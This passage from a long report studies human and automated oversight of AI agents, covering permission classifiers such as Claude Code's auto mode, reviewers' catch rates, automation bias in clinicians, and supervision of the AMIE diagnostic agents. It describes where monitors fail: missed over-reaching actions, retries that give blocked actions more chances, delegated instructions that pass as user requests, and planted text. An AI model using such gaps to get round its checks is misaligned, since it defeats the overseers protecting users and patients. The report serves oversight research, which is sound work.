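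| Refuse | The action leaks internal data; destroys audit records; steals credentials or grants unauthorised access; harasses a named person; or disables or deletes things in bulk to disrupt the service |

The last "ask" trigger most closely fits the case of the wrong weight, because a dose depends on the patient's current weight. But the model could apply it only if the earlier steps showed that nobody had checked the weight.

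An operator can adjust how readily Safety Sentry asks a person by setting a threshold, τ. If "refuse" is the most probable label, the action stops. Otherwise, the system divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". It executes the action if the result is at least τ and asks if it is lower. With probabilities of 0.6 for "execute", 0.3 for "ask" and 0.1 for "refuse", the result is about 0.67, so the system would execute the action at τ = 0.5 and ask at τ = 0.7. The best balance was at 0.78 for a password store but only 0.38 for a ticketing system, which fits the rule that higher stakes justify calling a person more often.

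Safety Sentry chose the right label for 91.0% of 1,436 test actions, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other models. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. For Opus, these figures were 13.5% and 14.8%.

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test, while the other models had only a prompt. On an email service left out of the training, its lead over Opus shrank to 4.6 points (85.4% against 80.8%), which could be chance with 198 test actions. On that service, Safety Sentry executed 7.7% of the actions it should have asked about first. The training data included a patient records system with invented patients.

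Recorded user preferences can help an agent decide when to call a person, but they can also lead to wrong decisions. In pairs of cases where a recorded preference changed the correct label, Safety Sentry was right 87.0% of the time when the preference was present, and Opus was right 56.5% of the time. In a separate test, contradictory or outdated permissions lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%. A hospital shouldn't let a dosing agent make fewer calls about a new patient because of a physician's old note saying she trusts the agent.

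### A minimum the model can't lower

Even at its best setting, Safety Sentry sometimes fails to ask. Where a hospital has a firm rule about when a person must approve something, it doesn't need a model to predict the answer. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, let a model propose how strictly to handle a case but have ordinary software set a minimum. Their system, Governed APA, prepares accounts for new employees and has three levels in order of strictness: standard, enhanced and human approval required. The final level is:

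final level = max(model's proposal, policy minimum)

The model can make the handling stricter but never more lenient. If its output is invalid, the software uses the level set by the organisation's rules. If several rules apply, the software uses the strictest one. Sensitive tasks then wait until a person approves them.

The test used 166 invented employee profiles, checked for realism by the company that supplied them. The policy required human approval for 43, all of which combined access to sensitive data with a managerial or contractor role. Without the minimum, the small model Qwen2.5 rated all 43 "enhanced", one level too low, and sent none to a person. With the minimum, all 43 went to a person.

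Neither result is surprising. The prompt didn't contain the policy, so Qwen2.5 had to guess when the company required approval, and a model given the policy might have done much better. The 43 out of 43 follows from the design, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge. The design is useful because this result doesn't depend on which model the company uses. However, it doesn't prevent unnecessary calls, because a minimum can't lower a level that is too strict. Even without the minimum, Llama 3.1 sent all 43 to a person, along with ten employees who didn't need approval.

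For the medication system, the policy could require a call to the pharmacist whenever a patient takes a blood thinner and has kidney function below a certain level. This would guarantee a call only if the data were right. One common estimate of kidney function is proportional to weight, so entering 85 kilograms instead of 58 would raise this patient's estimate by almost 50%. The software might then fail to call the pharmacist.

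### Claude Code's automatic permission check

Claude Code has a mode in which a second model takes over most approvals from the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read data skip this check, as do edits to files within the project. A classifier checks most other actions, including commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that is biased towards blocking. If the decision is to block, it evaluates the same information again with written reasoning.

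The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. This makes it harder for the agent to argue for a bad action, or for planted text to deceive both the agent and the classifier, as Wang, Li and Tian feared it could.

In a hierarchy, the classifier also checks the work an orchestrator delegates. The orchestrator's instruction looks like a user request to the worker, so the worker cannot tell when the user never asked for it. A second check runs when the worker returns its results, but it can only attach a warning.

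When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Cursor's similar system also returns the reason to the agent first. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that Cursor's system blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption.

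This design calls the user only when the agent is stuck, so nobody gets a call about a dangerous action that the classifier allows. In Anthropic's first published test, the two-stage check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, most of them presumably harmless, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

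Retries give a bad action more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and most agents probably change course, but the added risk is a good reason to allow the dosing agent only one correction. Anthropic's *permission modes* warns users not to treat the automatic check as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations, and a drug order is clearly one.

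### When nobody answers

A call is useful only if someone responds, and a physician, for example, may be in surgery. AWS warns that without time limits, an agent can wait forever. It recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it denies by default any action that still needs a person's approval. It also denies an action if the automatic check returns no verdict.

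When an agent refuses to make a software change, the files stay as they were, so refusing is usually safe. But a patient with an infection may get worse while an order waits, so the hospital has to choose a default for each kind of call. The orchestrator could message the treating physician, phone her after ten minutes, and phone the physician on call after twenty, with shorter times for urgent cases. No agent should treat silence as approval. For many antibiotics, poor kidney function affects the later doses more than the first, so the treating physician could authorise a standard first dose when she confirms the intent statement, and the agents could hold only the rest of the schedule.

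AWS also recommends monitoring how many requests are waiting. If the queue keeps growing, the hospital needs more reviewers or a better way of selecting cases. Raising the threshold just to shorten the queue would let more errors through without anyone having decided that the risk was acceptable.

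## How well people catch agents' mistakes

The hospital relies on the physician to notice errors in the draft order. The rule for when to call a person depends on their catch rate, the share of errors they notice. The pharmacist's 60% catch rate in the worked example was invented. Measured catch rates range from under 15% to about two-thirds, depending mostly on what people are looking for and whether they expect to find it.

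### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study comparing people with the automatic permission check in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the coding agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

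The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Each tester saw one dangerous command, so 1,053 is both the number of testers and the number of commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

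| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. The lower rate represents just six caught commands, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%, because testers usually missed the commands that got past the classifier.

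The fall in the catch rate over long sessions, from about 17% to about 5%, is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two rates therefore come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and Turan's model of reviewer capacity assumes it.

Anthropic published these results while making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. A developer whose own database was at risk might also have read the prompt more carefully than the testers, who had no project of their own at stake. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this experiment, so a high catch rate could partly reflect excessive blocking. That is unlikely, because the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's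 earlier test.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, but the approval rate can't establish this. If 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of all prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when the decision is larger. But they often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so neither rate measures how often they catch mistakes.

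Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

People catch mistakes much better when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players knew the game was testing them, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Over more than 40,000 plays, they caught 66.3% of threats on average and missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands.

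Some of the players' success came from blocking too much. Although 35.2% of them caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The players also differed from Anthropic's testers in many ways, so expectation can't explain the whole gap between 66.3% and 13.6%. But it probably explains much of it, which is a concern for a hospital where most orders are right. If 2% of drafts contain an error, a physician will see about 49 good ones for each bad one.

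### What experienced users do with the controls

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users ran more of their sessions on full automatic approval than new users did, but also interrupted more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the share of automatic sessions passed 40% among users after roughly 750 sessions, and that interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of work steps.

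Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves each step can refuse at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had the help they needed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from casual users from the start.

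Oversight also becomes less common as tasks get harder. Among agents that developers run through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of tool calls for simple tasks involved some human oversight, compared with 67% for complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts, either entirely or for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. A hospital that let physicians turn off the medication system's prompts should expect many of them, probably including some of the best, to do so.

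### Checking the wrong thing

Reviewers who look closely can still miss an error if their checks can't reveal it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it contained an error that failed an automatic test, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the test. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

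Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was hardly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have revealed little about whether they had succeeded.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards a test like this:

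| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people checked the code but only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to look over its own work. They usually recognised the defect once they had evidence that could reveal it. A reviewer therefore seems to need help choosing what to test more than a reminder to be careful. For the medication order, asking "who last weighed the patient, and when?" could reveal that the 85 kilograms is wrong, while "please check this draft" is a general request.

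Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they caught the defect, so counting clicks would be a poor way for employers to measure oversight.

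A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

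In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design a clearer display to help people catch mistakes by Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each. The first used the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, which participants found wordy and hard to return to. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a food order, when the cart contained only two of them.

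The second study compared three kinds of summary, and participants found the most errors with one based on the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. The third study tested a new interface that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report its effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

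| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Time taken to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 |

The study's 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error trusted the wrong answer more. A study this small could easily miss a real gain in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is more worrying for a hospital, because a confident physician has less reason to call a pharmacist.

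Participants who accepted a wrong answer often pointed out that the agent had followed a reasonable process. By contrast, in the approval experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, people who saw the agent's full log approved fewer unsafe requests. But those people also saw the user's original restriction, so they could check the log against it. Without such a standard, a log may mainly show that the agent did a lot of work.

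### When physicians receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) measured it in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

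The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The advice was optional, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

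If these scores average all six cases and the group given flawed advice did equally well on the three with correct advice, it scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Because every group used ChatGPT, part of the difference may come from losing correct help, and the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It does show that 20 hours of training didn't fully protect these physicians from flawed advice.

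Experienced reviewers are somewhat better at catching an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
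|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This study also compares radiologists' accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after right ones. Losing good advice can hardly explain the whole drop in accuracy, since even inexperienced radiologists would presumably rate more than one mammogram in five correctly without help. Even the most experienced radiologists rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

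Records from real clinics show the same problem on a smaller scale. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model built into the record system advised clinicians in 2024. Physicians on the review panel found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes, so clinicians caught at most 42% of the harmful advice. But the model's advice also led clinicians to remove a risk from their own first notes in 118 encounters, so the clinics may still have been safer with it.

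Clinicians can also reject good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of a similar system, in which a panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most urgent alerts and judged 91.8% of them to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases, though it may have judged them too harshly, because experts reading a record have more time than a clinician with a full waiting room. The calling rule includes the risk that a reviewer will overturn a correct result.

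Clinicians accept bad advice in some studies and reject good advice in others, and the reason is unclear. Acting on an urgent alert takes extra work, while accepting a suggested diagnosis saves work, so people may tend towards the easier response in each case. If so, clinicians will accept too many draft orders that need only a signature.

### When a pharmacist and a model do better together

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested a setup similar to the medication system. Six pharmacists from two hospitals looked for 91 prescribing errors in 40 complex invented cases, sometimes alone and sometimes with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They identified 61% of the errors with the model and 46% without it. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the pharmacists found 66% with the model. Ong and colleagues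 report this as 1.5 times the pharmacists' rate alone, which implies that they found about 44% without the model. The model alone found 52%.

Ong and colleagues' study contrasts with the studies of misleading advice. Its model made many mistakes, yet pharmacists using it did better than either the pharmacists or the model alone. Together, they would have found about 73% of serious errors if each had missed errors independently and the pair had kept every correct finding. They came fairly close to that, so the pharmacists and the model must often have missed different errors.

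The headline result is uncertain. With so few pharmacists, the overall difference between pharmacists working alone, pharmacists using the model and the model alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Only 29 of the errors could cause serious harm. For wrong dosage regimens, the pharmacists' success rate fell from 52% alone to 43% with the model. This drop may be due to chance or to the model's lack of information about local dosing rules. Either way, the study does not support using a model to check antibiotic doses.

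According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two working together. If so, physician supervision could make care worse in some parts of medicine. Anthropic's comparison nearly fits that pattern, since the testers added only 6 catches to the classifier's 937. The pharmacist study doesn't, because neither the pharmacist nor the model was good enough to make the other redundant. Before deciding who should review what, a hospital would have to measure which errors a reviewer catches that the software misses, since the reviewer's own catch rate doesn't show this.

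### What a software trial can show about a hospital

Most of the conditions in Anthropic's experiment also occur outside programming. People faced a long series of requests, nearly all harmless, and could approve each one with a single click. Hospitals have had the same experience with older software that warns about prescriptions. Ong and colleagues cite findings that physicians override as many as 95% of these alerts, many of which are irrelevant. The American health agency AHRQ similarly warns against assuming that people will review AI output effectively and consistently. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect poor catch rates wherever staff approve many routine requests, including in control rooms and factories.

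The 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to other settings. Physicians know that a patient could be hurt and that they will be held responsible, which ought to make them more careful than paid testers. Nurses and pharmacists may also catch what physicians miss. On the other hand, the danger was visible in the text of the dangerous commands, whereas a dose based on the wrong weight looks like any other dose. The potentially harmful answers that passed the guardrail tested by Wu and colleagues didn't look dangerous either. But Wu and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians reliably caught unsafe AI recommendations, so results within medicine vary widely. None of these studies gives a rate for industrial control rooms.

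Human review sometimes prevents harm outside experiments. In one incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer stopped a harmful change.

### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

None of these studies measured whether reviewers lose skill over months or years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents does erode reviewers' skills, and that the way agents are currently designed contributes to this.

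Mitchell and colleagues build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When a machine does the routine work, the operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, but still has to take over in the rare, difficult cases that call for the most practice. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because the user has to pursue a goal, follow a long, fast stream of output, judge each action as an expert would, and foresee its consequences, all through a screen designed around what the agent is doing.

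Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and use them to train later models. Because tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, this training would lead later models to produce more of them, making the next errors harder to notice. This is a reasonable worry about any system trained on approval, but they don't show that it has happened.

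The argument combines two effects that rest on rather different evidence. Loss of attention within a session fits Anthropic's results well. For a lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on programmers' own reports that their skills have declined and on studies of other kinds of AI use, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They call some of this evidence initial, which seems right.

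Dissanayake and colleagues found indirect evidence that skill matters. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If working with agents eroded programming skill, catch rates would probably fall too. But experience with agents had no detectable relationship with success, and a single session can't show the effects of years of use.

Mitchell and colleagues divide their remedies into six groups:

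- Strategic friction makes people think before they approve. For example, a reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's.
- Decision design saves attention for the choices that need it, by grouping related actions and letting software check whatever requires no judgement.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of fading attention, such as faster reviews of harder cases. It can also include planted errors.
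- Training includes regular practice at the task without AI, and learning to notice one's own fatigue.
- Scheduling covers breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Role design gives reviewers the necessary expertise and removes any reward for approving quickly.

They recommend combining several of these methods, because breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when a reviewer is too tired to notice the need for them. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on whatever is measured instead of reviewing well. For example, a physician who knows that the hospital times her reviews can leave an order open while she does something else.

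Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these remedies. Most come from earlier research on automation, but a couple of the monitoring measures are new, including one that tracks whether an agent's style becomes more confident as its reviewer tires. Earlier experiments found that making people think first can reduce overreliance, though users tend to like such systems less. The idea is at least practical enough for a clinical trial. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used a diagnostic system in which the clinician and the AI assessed the case independently before the AI combined their assessments.

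*Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to testing feedback from planted errors. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Their confidence didn't become more accurate. Since every participant received the feedback, practice could account for some of the improvement.

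Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Their answer to the second objection, that better explanations and logs will be enough, is stronger. People need attention to read explanations, and the work reduces that attention. The third study of Magentic-UI also shows that a better display can increase confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

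The third objection is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that people with conflicting needs will always disagree about what an agent should have done. But better agents also create a problem for Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals, because as errors become rarer, reviewers have less reason to expect one and less chance to practise finding them. Total harm may fall even as people get worse at catching the errors that remain.

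For the medication order, the easiest remedy is probably to have the physician enter two things before the draft appears: the dosing interval she expects and a weight that she or a nurse has confirmed at the bedside. The software would then show her any difference from the agents' figures. This takes perhaps half a minute and, unlike signing, requires her to look at the patient or ask someone who has.

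The hospital could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in draft orders. The pharmacy's software would have to reject every planted order, even a signed one. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. At one planted error in every 50 orders, this would take 5,000 orders. Planting errors more often would be quicker, but physicians would come to expect them, as the players of the browser game did, and would probably catch a larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones.

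## The final safety decision and the person who answers for it

In Anthropic's experiment, software caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so catching mistakes can't be the only reason to have a person make the final decision. A final safety decision is the judgement that a result is safe enough to act on, made by someone who answers for it. In the medication system, the physician makes that decision when she signs the order. Two studies of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat, examined a situation similar to hers.

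### How g-AMIE divides the work

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of AMIE that may take a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle, that is tailored to the patient. A physician later reviews the case at a time that suits her and decides what the patient should be told.

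Three agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash prepare the case:

- The dialogue agent interviews the patient in three phases. It first takes a general history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that help to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what it has understood, invites corrections and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
- The guardrail agent reads each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the guardrail agent rewrites it, with at most three attempts so that the patient doesn't wait too long.
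- The note-writing agent turns the conversation into a standard medical note with four parts: what the patient reports, what someone has measured or observed, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. It writes them in that order, so the diagnoses and plan build on facts it has already set down. It then drafts a message to the patient.

The physician sees the note and the message next to the full transcript. She can edit any part of the note or message, and then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Ten physicians helped design this screen, and they wanted the transcript on it so they could check the note against what the patient had said. For example, one of g-AMIE's notes left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The guardrail agent checks only for forbidden advice, so the physician has to catch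 omissions like this.

### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times: once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians followed the same ban on giving advice and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then made the final decisions without knowing who had conducted the interview, and 19 others rated the results.

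| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual advice withheld | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall result rated favourably, including the final decision | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The 90.0% depends on one rater's judgement in each case. The rater did not think g-AMIE had definitely given advice in any of the other six scenarios, but it is hard to decide what counts as advice. When three people labelled older AMIE conversations for advice, they agreed only 80% of the time. A borderline example from the new study was a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

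A language model scored the diagnoses by comparing each answer with the condition written into the scenario. The scores probably understate what the clinicians can do, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they take a history, and these physicians had to suppress that habit without training for the task. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether g-AMIE is better than a physician in an ordinary clinic.

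Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study, so this saving isn't a result of the randomised comparison. Typing to a patient may be slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be smaller. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer, and the physicians described the work as demanding.

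### When physicians edit a good draft

The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's notes improved diagnostic quality in 4 of 60 scenarios, lowered it in 13 and left it about the same in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in twenty. This is moderate evidence that the edits had a harmful effect on this one measure, and fairly good evidence against a large benefit.

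The same physicians helped more when a person had written the draft. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 20% of cases drafted by early-career physicians and 16.7% of those drafted by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Part of the difference is probably statistical. A high rating can fall further than it can rise, so even random changes to a highly rated draft would tend to lower its rating. But a hospital would face the same problem with any accurate system, because most of what the reviewer changes would already be right.

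The rating also did not reflect some purposes of the edits. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for its list of diagnoses, though a rater may have wanted to keep those reasons. They also added warnings and arranged more urgent care. According to a qualitative review, they consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, which could matter a lot to a patient without changing the diagnosis. Edits also tended to improve follow-up plans but worsen the choice of tests.

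Experts disagreed about the final decisions too. The raters considered the physician's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3% they thought the message needed different editing, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. The screen's design may explain some of this, since physicians could only send a message or request another consultation, and several wanted to contact the patient themselves. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that a second experienced physician would sign the same order.

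Vedadi and colleagues measured what reviewers do to ordinary drafts, most of them good, and the physician in the medication system would mostly see drafts like these. The researchers didn't plant dangerous errors in the drafts, so their study can't show how many the physicians would have stopped.

### One hundred real patients

AMIE's first test in a working clinic took place in Boston between April and November 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. This version was allowed to discuss diagnoses, and it told patients about possible ones to raise with their clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary, then examined the patient and decided on treatment, as usual.

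A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. Seven physicians took turns in this role, with instructions to interrupt under any of four conditions:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- serious emotional distress caused by the conversation;
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement;
- a request from the patient to stop.

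No supervisor stopped a conversation. Three times, a supervisor spoke to the patient, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one.

Eight weeks later, a panel used the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses for the 98 who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list had included the right diagnosis in 88 cases (90%) and had ranked it first in 55 (56%). Physicians who didn't know the source of each diagnosis and treatment plan compared AMIE's with the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

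The study found no significant difference, but with 98 patients it could have missed a real one. The comparison was also uneven, because the clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Neither patients nor clinicians received AMIE's plans, so the study didn't test what happens when a clinician has to approve one. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both this study and the g-AMIE trial.

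In 16 (27%) of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported having no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. This less prominent result matters for anyone who relies on human review. Staff had to email these documents, and a better connection to the clinic's record system would presumably help. The clinicians in this study still saw the patient, so missing the documents did little harm. Missing a draft order that awaited a signature would have been much more serious.

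### What zero stops can prove

Suppose supervisors stop a share p of conversations in the long run. The chance of seeing no stops in 100 independent conversations is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3%, using a one-sided 95% bound. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 3% of those would be about 43 stopped conversations. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 conversations without a stop. The bound also applies only to patients like those in the study. It excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints and emergencies, and its participants knew that someone was watching.

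A stop also requires that the conversation become dangerous and that the supervisor notice. If one conversation in 20 were dangerous and supervisors noticed one danger in five, they would stop 1% of conversations. A run of 100 conversations would then have a 37% chance of passing without a stop, even though about five would be dangerous. The absence of stops is therefore compatible with a safe system and attentive supervisors, or with a less safe system and poor ones.

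Other evidence makes the second possibility less likely. The three remarks suggest that supervisors were paying attention, and physicians who later reviewed conversations they hadn't supervised rated nearly all of them favourably. But nobody tested the supervisors with a dangerous conversation. Researchers could use actors and scripted errors to measure how often supervisors catch a mistake, without putting a patient at risk.

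### Four reasons for a human decision

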